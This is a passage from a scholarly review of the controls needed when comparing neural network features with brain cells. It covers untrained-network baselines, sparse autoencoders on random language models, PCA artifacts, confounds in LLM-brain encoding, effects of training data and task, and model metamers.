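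The test used 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, with seven images in each of three styles for each of 16 numbers. One style had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density constant, and a third used varied shapes within an outline of constant size. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found an effect of number (p < 0.01) but no significant effect of style or of the interaction between number and style. In the final layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met this criterion. Their tuning curves looked almost identical to those of monkey neurons.

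Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights. 12.8% of the units passed, and these also had monkey-like tuning curves. Zhang and Wu then repeated the test on a trained network, using more than the original seven images for each combination of number and style. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80.

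They attribute the original result to testing so many units with so few images. Luck alone can't explain it, because if no unit responded to number, only about 1% would pass, or some 370 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. The requirement that style have no significant effect is probably more important. A test with few images misses many real effects of style, so it lets through units that also respond to the size or shape of the dots, while a test with more images detects those effects. The fall to zero therefore means that no unit responds to number regardless of how the dots look, though units may still respond to number in part.

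A trained network can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained one to name the number of dots, 68.4% of its units were selective, and about 60% remained selective with 100 images per combination. Even this network had not learned a very abstract concept of number. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training.

The averaged tuning curves are weak evidence as well. Researchers group the units by the number that produces the strongest response and average each group, so each average would peak at its group's number even if the responses were noise. The gradual decline on either side could come from the images, since 10 dots look more like 12 dots than like 30.

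Other researchers took the result from untrained networks as a discovery about brains. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and found units tuned to number. In the full study, published in 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues traced this tuning to units whose response steadily rises or falls as number increases. Random connections can combine the two kinds so that their total peaks at an intermediate number. Nasr and colleagues had found few units of either kind in their trained network, and silencing those few hardly changed the tuned units, so the two networks may not get their tuning in the same way.

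Two experiments show that these units carry information about number, but neither tested whether the original network needs them for its own task, classifying objects. Nasr and colleagues fed the responses of their selective units into a small additional network, which learned to judge whether two images had the same number of dots and was right 81% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found that removing units tuned to empty images specifically impaired judgments of zero. Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that number detectors were not critical to how the whole population of units represents number.

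### Face-selective units

Face cells are among the best-known neurons in the monkey's visual cortex. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for similar units in 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. They used 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category (p < 0.001, uncorrected for the number of units tested). On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units (0.6%) in the last convolutional layer met this criterion.

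The missing correction has a limited effect. A unit with no preference would pass the test for preferring faces to one other category by luck about once in 2,000 tries, so chance would produce at most 22 such units, and fewer that pass for all five. The selected units also preferred faces in image sets not used to select them, and they responded less to upside-down faces, as monkey face cells do. Their average selectivity did not differ detectably from that of 158 monkey neurons, although the two distributions had different shapes.

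The preference for faces is real, but the network also has units that prefer other objects. Among the units that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 465 preferred faces, 772 horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and seven hands. When they tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, 39 had selective units. The more similar the network's responses to a category's images, the more selective units that category tended to have (r = 0.59). Pictures of faces share a simple layout, and a large set of random filters will include some that respond to it.

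The label "face cell" may be too narrow for the brain as well. Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded neurons in and around the face areas of macaques while the animals viewed hundreds of non-face objects. How a cell responded to those objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. How selective a unit appears also depends on the measure used. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several selectivity measures to the units of AlexNet and got divergent estimates.

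Training still changes face-selective units. Baek and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, on a version with no recognisable faces, and on a version with an added category of faces. All the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than untrained ones. With the added faces, the remaining units became more selective and the network got better at detecting faces. Without faces, both selectivity and detection got worse. Monkeys raised without seeing faces also fail to develop normal face areas. Finding face-selective units in both brains and networks is therefore no evidence of learning, but finding that experience changes their tuning in similar ways could be.

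Untrained networks also do poorly on harder tasks. In *Challenging the Classical View*, researchers trained a classifier on an untrained network's features from two views of each face, then tested it on a third view. The classifier identified facial expressions at close to chance and the person only 6–14% of the time, depending on the layer. So a brain-like ability to recognise people from different angles would be better evidence of a learned computation than a preference for faces would be.

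### Place-like units in networks that do not navigate

Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love applied the same control to spatial cells in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They showed object-recognition networks the views a simulated animal would see while moving around a virtual room. Many units resembled place cells, border cells (which fire near walls) or head-direction cells. Untrained versions of the networks contained such units too.

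Views from neighbouring positions look alike, so a unit that responds to any part of the scene will tend to be active in one region of the room. This is enough to produce a place-like map even if the network doesn't compute position.

Luo, Mok and Love also tested whether these units were needed to recover spatial information. They fitted linear decoders to estimate the simulated animal's location and heading from the network's activity. After they excluded the units with the most obvious spatial tuning, the remaining units still carried the information. The networks never had to navigate, so this tests which units carry the information, not how a network would use it. It does imply that finding place-like units is weak evidence that a network computes position. Real place cells can keep firing in the right place in the dark, which an image network could not do, so a comparison without visual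 cues would be a much harder test.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with autoencoders trained on randomized versions of the same models. Some of these versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another had the models' weights from before training.

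To score each feature, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from the passages that activated it most. The language model was then given passages with some words marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model tested, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well.

A further control helps to explain why. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method is therefore not so lenient that anything passes. What the random models keep is the identity of the words. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of word features, x = Dz, where z has few active entries and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

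Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. If one entry stands for "cat", an autoencoder can recover a "cat" feature from the random layer. The feature is in the network's activity, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. The layers of a real transformer are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with the "zero if negative" rule also preserve sparse structure and may add to it.

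Features in the trained models did respond to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of a feature's activity across words, which is zero for a feature active on only one word and three bits for one equally active on eight. They stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, and that their result concerns only what can be concluded from the average scores.

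Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Interpretability scores separated the two in single-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. In chess, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a concept in language often corresponds to a rare word, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as an attack on two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single rare item in the input. Comparison with a random model is therefore most important for features close to the input.

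Korznikov and colleagues later put the randomness into the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that decide when each feature is active stayed random. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They reported the following scores:

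| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary. But the soft-frozen version, which lost only about six points of explained variance, is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still gain a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully frozen parts are a stricter test.

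### Controlling false discoveries

An untrained network does not solve the problem of lucky matches in a large dictionary. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes a statistical remedy called knockoffs. For every feature, the method creates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the property of interest beyond what the originals already carry. A regression then predicts the property from the originals and copies together. Each feature j gets the score

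W_j = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

If a feature is irrelevant, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method chooses a threshold t so that

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This should keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

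The study applied the method to film reviews labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a small language model. It kept 129 features, of which up to about 13 could be expected to be false. It describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a feature for place names may be genuine but unrelated to whether a reviewer liked a film. The guarantee also assumes that a bell-shaped distribution fits the features well, which is doubtful for activity that is mostly zero.

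The knockoff method tests whether a feature is associated with a label, not whether the network learned it. A random language model could have a feature for the word "terrible", and this feature might well pass the test. To use knockoffs for comparisons with brains, researchers could replace the film ratings with a neuron's responses. They would still have to run the procedure on an untrained network to see how many of the surviving matches depend on training.

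### Waves from smooth noise

Some motifs are patterns of activity over time rather than properties of single units. Researchers often look for them with principal component analysis. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that this method can produce apparent oscillations from data that contain none, as long as the data change smoothly. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording call such patterns hallucinations.

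The waves arise much as they did from the place-cell targets in navigation networks, except that similarity here depends on distance in time instead of space. A random walk, in which each step adds noise to the current position, gives a similar result. With many dimensions and many steps, its kth component completes k/2 cycles over the recording and has a share of the variance proportional to 1/k². The largest component therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance, even though every step is random. Plotting the two largest components against each other gives a smooth arc that looks like an orderly process.

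Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all carry one signal z(t), recorded in separate sessions so that neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

aᵢ·z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢτᵢ·z′(t)

where aᵢ is the strength of its response and z′ is the rate of change of the signal. The analysis finds a second component shaped like z′, even though there is only one signal.

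Researchers can make the same mistake with artificial networks. The activity in a language model's residual stream can drift from layer to layer like a random walk. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that finding such a walk does not reveal a pattern in how the layers process the data. If researchers plot a brain's activity over time and a network's activity over layers, the plots may trace similar arcs simply because both kinds of activity change gradually.

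A simple check is to analyse only half of the recording. The phantom waves' cycles lengthen or shorten with the period analysed, so they should become half as long, whereas a real oscillation should keep its frequency. Researchers can also run noise as smooth as the data through the same analysis to see whether it produces similar waves. This problem does not affect the shared dimensions that Chen and Bonner found, because those dimensions describe responses to separate photographs rather than successive moments.

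### Word position and sentence length

Schrimpf and colleagues compared language models with brain responses in 2021, and they also tested untrained models. Some of the untrained models matched the brain responses surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the architecture itself might make a model more brain-like.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, concentrating on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Earlier analyses had split the sentences at random between fitting the encoding model and testing it, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both sets. Because fMRI signals change slowly, consecutive sentences produce similar responses, and a model tested this way can score well by identifying which passage a sentence comes from. Feghhi and colleagues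 built a predictor that contained no language, only the assumption that nearby sentences in a passage should have similar responses. It outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the variance they explained.

They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data, and asked what a language model adds to simpler predictors:

added variance = R²(simple predictors + model) − R²(simple predictors)

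Here R² is the share of variance that the regression explains in new data. If the simple predictors explain 10% of the variance, an untrained model explains 8%, and the two together explain 10%, then the model adds nothing to the simple predictors, though its 8% alone could be mistaken for a resemblance to the brain. Feghhi and colleagues found essentially this pattern. Once they included each sentence's length and position in the passage, untrained models explained no further variance.

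Trained models did add something, but much of their score came from sentence length, position and static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. (The researchers had replaced pronouns with the words they referred to.) Word senses and sentence structure explained a small further amount. The match with word meaning depends on learning, because embeddings come from training on text. But it doesn't require the computations that distinguish a large language model from a table of words, so it can't confirm a circuit that interpretability researchers find in such a model. Only the small remainder might be relevant to such a claim.

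*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (Nima Hadidi and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions. Position and word rate (the number of words in a given time) fully accounted for the scores of untrained models and predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did. The two teams overlap and used the same datasets, so this is not independent confirmation. Larger recordings of people listening to long stories might reveal a greater contribution from context.

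### Random wiring as a biological starting point

Baek and colleagues see their untrained networks as a model of the brain before any experience. They argue that random connections between successive stages give a young animal rough selectivity, which experience then sharpens. Kim and colleagues make the same argument for the number sense. KAIST, the Korean university where both teams work, says innate cognitive functions arise from the statistical complexity of the wiring, even without learning.

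Some biological evidence fits this. Monkeys about a month old already have neurons broadly tuned to faces, in the same regions where adults have face cells. People blind from birth also have areas in the visual cortex that prefer particular categories, including faces. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026) reports that a model with random connections predicts some properties of recorded brain activity. For example, components with more variance changed more slowly in recordings from the cortex and hippocampus, as the model predicted. But smooth noise can produce the same ordering in a short recording, so this match also needs the noise control.

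If the reply is right, it supports the claim that the motif recurs, since a brain and an untrained network could both have face-selective or number-selective cells for the same reason. It also supports the claim that an animal can have some selectivity without experience. But it doesn't support the claims that a trained network learned the feature, that its task requires the feature, or that it uses the feature. Those claims matter most to interpretability researchers, who want to know what a network learned in training.

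The reply also doesn't explain why face cells cluster in the same few regions in different monkeys, since the selective units in Baek and colleagues' networks were spread across many filters. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that genes may determine where face cells survive, and even how the random wiring forms. Physiologists could test their model in very young monkeys. More units in the untrained networks preferred horns than faces, so if random wiring produces the first face cells, these monkeys should also have many cells that prefer other objects with a simple, consistent shape.

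## Shared training data as the cause of agreement

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that a match with the brain depends on learning, but it can't show why the network learned the matching feature. The task may have required that feature, or almost any system that learns from similar images may develop it.

### Edge filters without object recognition

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle, in one small part of the visual field and within a limited range of spatial frequencies. The Gabor filters in the first layer of an image classifier have the same three properties. Olshausen and Field (1996) showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that an algorithm can learn similar filters without being trained to recognise objects.

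The algorithm describes a patch of a photograph, I(x,y), as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ(x,y). The patterns stay the same for all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ differ from patch to patch. It minimises

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The constant σ sets the scale of the coefficients. Several choices of S work, including |x| and log(1 + x²). Suppose S is |x| and σ is 1. Two coefficients of 1 then give a penalty of 2, but a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, gives a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours descriptions with a few large coefficients over descriptions with many small ones.

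Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. For each patch, the algorithm found the best coefficients, then adjusted the patterns to reduce the average remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were small, oriented and selective for scale, and closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. They were less elongated, however, at an average of 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells.

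Edges emerge because they describe photographs compactly. When a single edge crosses a patch, a code made of single pixels needs a coefficient for every pixel that differs from the average. A code made of long stripes needs many sets of stripes that add up at the edge and cancel elsewhere. One short, oriented pattern along the edge can describe much of it.

Two controls show that the learned edges depend on both the photographs and the objective. The same algorithm learned single pixels from images made of scattered single pixels, and stripes from images made of stripes, so the sparseness penalty alone does not explain the edges. Photographs alone aren't enough either, since principal component analysis of photographs yields patterns that mostly look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) explains that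 this method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. An edge is a place where waves of many spatial frequencies line up, and pairwise correlations do not capture that alignment.

Photographs and a general pressure towards sparse codes are thus enough to produce edge filters. The filters are real in both the cortex and the classifier, but the match is weak evidence that object recognition requires them, because a network trained on the same photographs for a different task would probably develop them too. This explanation is strongest for the first stage of vision. Olshausen and Field did not account for cells that respond to the direction of motion, or for the more complex responses of later stages.

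### Changing what an animal sees

If images shape edge filters in the brain, changing what an animal sees should change those filters. Physiologists have raised cats with one eye covered, with goggles that show mainly one orientation, or with horizontal lines in one eye and vertical lines in the other. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) compares six such conditions with three sparse coding models trained on photographs filtered to imitate what each group of cats had seen.

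All three models reproduced the main changes in every condition. In cats whose eyes were covered alternately, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that 91% of cells responded to only one eye. The main model gave 89%, up from 17% with normal input. When the two eyes saw different orientations, cells in the model tended to prefer the orientation their own eye had seen, as in the cats, but the shift towards responding to one eye was smaller than in the animals, at 31%. Experimental results also vary, and another study of alternating eyes found that only 55% of cells responded to one eye.

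*Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* adds that kittens raised with goggles develop sharper tuning for the orientation they experienced and broader tuning for the others. None of the sparse coding models has to recognise objects, so these results support the view that the statistics of the input shape the filters. But physiologists already knew most of the effects the models reproduced. Hunt and colleagues therefore propose a new test in which they would raise animals with computer-generated noise containing a few extremely bright or dark pixels. The models predict small, spot-like receptive fields, even when half of the input is natural scenes. Ordinary noise has much less effect in the models, so the experiment would test the role of sparseness specifically.

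Visual experience cannot fully explain edge filters in the brain. Some receptive field structure exists before an animal opens its eyes, and it also develops in animals raised in the dark. Natural scenes might still be responsible if evolution adapted the wiring to them over many generations. The statistics of images would then have shaped both the network and the brain, although only the network would have learned from images directly. Raising an animal differently cannot test this, because the animal keeps its inherited wiring.

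### How movement selects a type of spatial cell

An animal's movements also affect its visual input. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a layered network on what a simulated rat would see in a virtual room. The network had no memory and no navigation task. Each layer looked for outputs y(t) that change as slowly as possible, which means minimising

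Δ(y) = average of (dy/dt)²

Every output had to have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, so no output could stay constant or duplicate another. A final step made the outputs sparse.

Which outputs are slowest depends on how the rat moves. In a square room, the candidates are waves with l and m half-cycles across the two sides of the room and n cycles for one full turn of the head. Their Δ is proportional to

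l² + m² + 4v²n²

where v is the turning speed, in full turns, divided by the running speed, in room lengths. With v = 32, one cycle of dependence on heading adds 4,096 to this sum, while one half-cycle across the room adds only 1. The slowest outputs therefore ignore heading, and the sparse step turns them into place cells. With v = 0.08, a cycle of dependence on heading adds only about 0.03. The slowest outputs then ignore position, and the network develops head-direction cells.

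When the simulated animal instead kept its gaze on a slowly moving spot on the wall, the units responded when the animal looked at a particular part of the wall, regardless of where it stood. Physiologists have described similar spatial-view cells in monkeys. The learning rule, architecture and room were the same each time.

Rats have place cells and head-direction cells at the same time. Franzius and colleagues obtained both under more realistic simulated movement by training two groups of units, one of which learned less during fast turns. This doesn't establish whether rats regulate learning in the same way. But if a network and an animal both have place cells, researchers should check whether the network's cells still appear when the simulated movements change before attributing them to the demands of navigation.

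### The same network with different images

For later stages of vision, researchers can train the same kind of network on very different images. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) trained three networks with the same architecture and self-supervised method, which needs no labels. Each learned from ten million images. One saw everyday pictures from sources such as Instagram and street views, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. The researchers then used encoding models to predict people's brain responses to ordinary photographs.

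Training made all three networks more similar to the brain, including the one trained on images of fluorescent cell structures. People rarely see anything like those images, so a network can become more similar to the brain without learning from the kinds of scenes people see. The improvement could come from properties that very different images share, such as edges at many scales. But the network trained on everyday pictures scored highest in both the primary visual cortex and a prefrontal region, so similar scenes probably explain part of the match.

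The comparison gives the network trained on everyday pictures an advantage, because it is the only one of the three whose training images resembled the test photographs. Researchers could measure this advantage by also showing people satellite and microscope images. If the same network still predicted brain activity best, it would be hard to attribute its lead to familiarity with the test images.

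*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites a large study in which networks trained on ImageNet's everyday objects matched the human brain much better than networks trained only on places or only on faces. A larger version of ImageNet brought no significant improvement. The content of the images may therefore matter more than their number, but changing a labelled dataset usually changes the task as well. For example, a network trained only on faces cannot learn to distinguish dogs from chairs.

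These scores describe whole populations of units. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* gives an example closer to a single feature. Human visual cortex has extensive areas that respond to bodies, but a network trained on ImageNet developed very few body-selective units, possibly because ImageNet contains too little variety in poses and social interactions. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture with the same objective on images that have more of both. If body-selective units became common, the images would explain the earlier mismatch, and it would not be evidence that networks process bodies differently.

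Video from cameras worn by infants is closer to human experience than a collection of photographs. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on 200 hours of video from one child. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours from 34 young children. Their network receives one video frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and predicts the rest of the later frame. It retained most of the performance of versions trained on much more varied videos, and Aw and colleagues report that its internal activity resembles brain responses.

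This result suggests that such a resemblance can arise without internet photographs or human-written labels. The case for shared data still stands, because infant video makes the network's experience more like a human's. The result also shows that the learning method matters. A different video network, V-JEPA2, predicted simple interactions between hands and objects almost perfectly after its usual training, but not after training only on the infant video. Comparing individual features would be more useful for interpretability, and *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) has begun to examine single units in a network trained on a child's experience.

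### The same images with a different task

The opposite experiment keeps the images and changes the training task. Mehta and Bonner (2026) did this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* by relabeling the photographs in ImageNet. They ran the photographs through an existing network and divided them in half along the first principal component of its activity. Each further component doubled the number of classes, so three components gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these labels.

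Networks trained on only eight broad classes matched activity in macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes. They also agreed more closely with people's judgments of which objects are similar, even when they were trained on about 1% of the photographs and the 1,000-class networks were trained on all of them. Learning fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, therefore seems unnecessary for this kind of agreement.

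Shared images alone cannot explain the match between networks and the brain, because the training task also affects it. In another condition of the experiment, Mehta and Bonner kept the photographs and architecture the same but derived the classes from the raw pixels, which grouped the photographs by properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on those classes matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

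Training made little difference to the scores in early human visual cortex, however, and in the macaque's primary visual cortex the untrained network matched best. Even before training, a convolutional network's architecture gives it much of the similarity that RSA measures in these areas. A high score for the primary visual cortex is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned edge filters, even though networks can learn such filters from photographs.

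The labels may have contributed to the match in the higher areas. Mehta and Bonner took their main labels from CLIP and AlexNet, which learned from captions and category names written by people. In a further test, they defined eight classes by whether things are natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors. These distinctions are already known to organise the human visual cortex, so the labels gave the network part of that organisation.

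Human labels probably don't fully explain the agreement, though. Labels derived from DINOv3, a self-supervised network, gave similar results. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) also reports a brain-like similarity structure in a network that learned to distinguish individual images without category labels. But people choose what to photograph and how to frame it, so even an unlabelled collection partly reflects human attention.

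Another comparison shows that the training objective matters when the images are the same. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2026) describes networks that predict what the eye will see when it moves to another part of a scene. Their alignment score with the visual cortex was 0.088 higher than that of a network with the same architecture that learned to classify objects from the same data. Together with the result for pixel-based classes, this makes it unlikely that the images alone or the task alone determine how brain-like the later stages become.

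### Agreement inherited through human text

Language models raise a different problem because human brains produced the text they learn from, whereas a forest looks much the same whether or not a human brain ever processes it. Suppose researchers find features for fear, anger and joy in a model, and the model represents fear as more similar to anger than to joy, as people do. People describe fear and anger in overlapping situations and vocabulary, so a model that predicts their writing well is likely to learn this arrangement whether or not it would have developed anything similar on its own.

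A language model's agreement with human concepts is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between two systems that learned separately from the world, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Similarly, someone who has only read a witness's statement can't confirm it the way a second witness could.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the match is 0.8 if any capable learner would organise emotions this way, and 0.75 if the organisation is peculiar to humans and the model learned it from their text. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, so the match hardly supports independent convergence. If an artifact of the analysis would produce the same match with a probability of 0.05, the likelihood ratio for the features being present is 16 under the first explanation and 15 under the second, so the match is strong evidence for the features either way.

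Text can influence a comparison of visual systems too. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to predict a language model's representation of each photograph's caption. These networks matched human brain activity in the ventral and parietal regions significantly better than all the other networks tested. They also outperformed networks trained to name categories in the same photographs, so the photographs could not explain the improvement.

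A person who captions a photograph has already looked at it and decided what to mention, so captions used as a training target include some of the results of human visual processing. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) compares activity in the cortex with vision models given photographs and language models given captions. A match with the language models therefore does not establish that they arrived at the brain's representation independently.

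Macaques provide a partial test because they have no human language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues) reports that large language models accurately predict visual responses in monkeys as well as humans. A language model can therefore predict activity in a brain that language did not shape. But the model could still have learned its organisation from human descriptions of what people see, and macaques share much of their visual system with humans through common ancestry.

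A more direct test would be to remove a concept from the training text. Researchers could exclude passages that name or describe fear, train a new model, and check whether the fear feature still appears. If it disappeared, the original model had probably depended on those passages to learn it. If it remained, they would have to determine whether indirect references were enough to produce it, since people reveal fear through actions as well as words.

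The strongest evidence for independent convergence would come from a system trained without human output. For example, researchers could train an agent by reward in a simulated world with predators and look for an internal state that appears when a predator is near, lasts after it has gone, and makes the agent more cautious. They would have to specify these properties beforehand, or they could label almost any response to danger "fear". Ablating the state should reduce the caution. A match with an animal's brain would be much harder to attribute to copying, although the designers would still have chosen the predators and rewards.

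### Experiments that separate the explanations

A feature may depend on both the images and the task, so researchers need to vary the two separately. A third kind of experiment compares animals that live in different surroundings.

| Experiment | If the match remains | If the match disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data, keep the task | The match does not require the original data, but statistics common to both datasets may still explain it | Something in the original data was necessary for the match |
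| Change the task, keep the data | The original task is unnecessary, so the data, the architecture or a demand common to both tasks may explain the match | The data and architecture are not sufficient for the match |
| Compare species with different visual surroundings | The differences in surroundings do not matter for this feature, but common ancestry or common needs may | The surroundings may explain the match, unless differences in anatomy, ancestry or behaviour do |

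Changing the training data tests whether shared data causes agreement only if the change removes the suspected cause. Chen and Bonner found dimensions shared by networks with different training data, but two collections of everyday photographs share many statistics. Removing a specific property is more informative than choosing another collection. If researchers suspect that straight edges in buildings explain a feature, they could train on images without buildings while keeping the same objects to classify. A feature that still appears after every change of data and task may come from the architecture.

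The two kinds of change work best together. Suppose researchers train networks on each combination of two image sets and two tasks. If a feature appears with both tasks but only one image set, the images are the better explanation, and if it appears with both image sets but only one task, the task is the better explanation. If it appears in only one of the four combinations, neither the images nor the task alone explains it. The researchers should look for the feature in individual units or directions rather than in a population score.

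To compare species, researchers could record video from the viewpoints of two animals, such as one that lives in dense forest and one that lives on open plains. They would train one copy of a network on each set of videos and compare both copies with the brains of both species. If each animal's cells better matched the network trained on its own surroundings, shared visual statistics would be a strong explanation for the agreement. If both networks matched both animals equally well, the differences between forest and plain would not matter to the feature.

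The best species to compare would be close relatives that live in very different surroundings, because they differ less in inherited anatomy. Raising animals of one species in different surroundings removes most of the remaining difference in ancestry, but it tests only what each animal learns in its lifetime. If the species differ, and animals raised in the other species' surroundings still have the cells typical of their own, then evolution probably produced the difference rather than individual experience.

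## Where brains and networks differ, and findings confirmed without a brain

A network can predict brain activity well and still respond identically to two images that look nothing alike to a person. Differences like this limit what researchers can learn about the brain from a network. They aren't necessarily evidence against a feature researchers have described in the network, because a network may have features that no animal has.

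### Model metamers

Each layer of a network discards some information. If a layer consisted of one unit that added two pixel values, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) would produce the same activation in that layer and therefore in every later one. Discarding detail is useful when the detail is irrelevant to the task, as the direction of the light is to recognising a chair. If a network recognises objects the way people do, two images that produce the same activations should look like the same kind of object to a person.

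Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, images that a network treats as identical to a natural one. They chose a photograph x and a layer f, started from random noise x′, and changed the noise step by step to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

They accepted the resulting image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and the network put both images in the same category. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

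Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from late layers often looked like noise. People's accuracy at recognising them fell to near chance by the last layers of all ten standard image networks. Four of these networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks predict the visual cortex. Self-supervised networks did little better. Two networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

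Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered very slightly to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Across 26 image networks, how recognisable a layer's metamers were did not correlate significantly with how well that layer predicted activity in any of four visual areas.

Other networks also failed to recognise most of the late metamers, and they tended to do best on the ones that people recognised best. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks. People might have quirks of their own, but nobody can make metamers for a human brain, because that would require access to all its responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, because changes to training and architecture removed many of them from networks.

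In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched each image to several networks at once. Late metamers from a single network were still unrecognisable. Those from a group of convolutional networks were recognisable, but those from a group of vision transformers, which use attention heads instead of convolutions, were not. The researchers judged the images using other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so the result still needs a test with people. If it holds, what several convolutional networks share is closer to human vision than any one of them is, much as Chen and Bonner found for shared dimensions.

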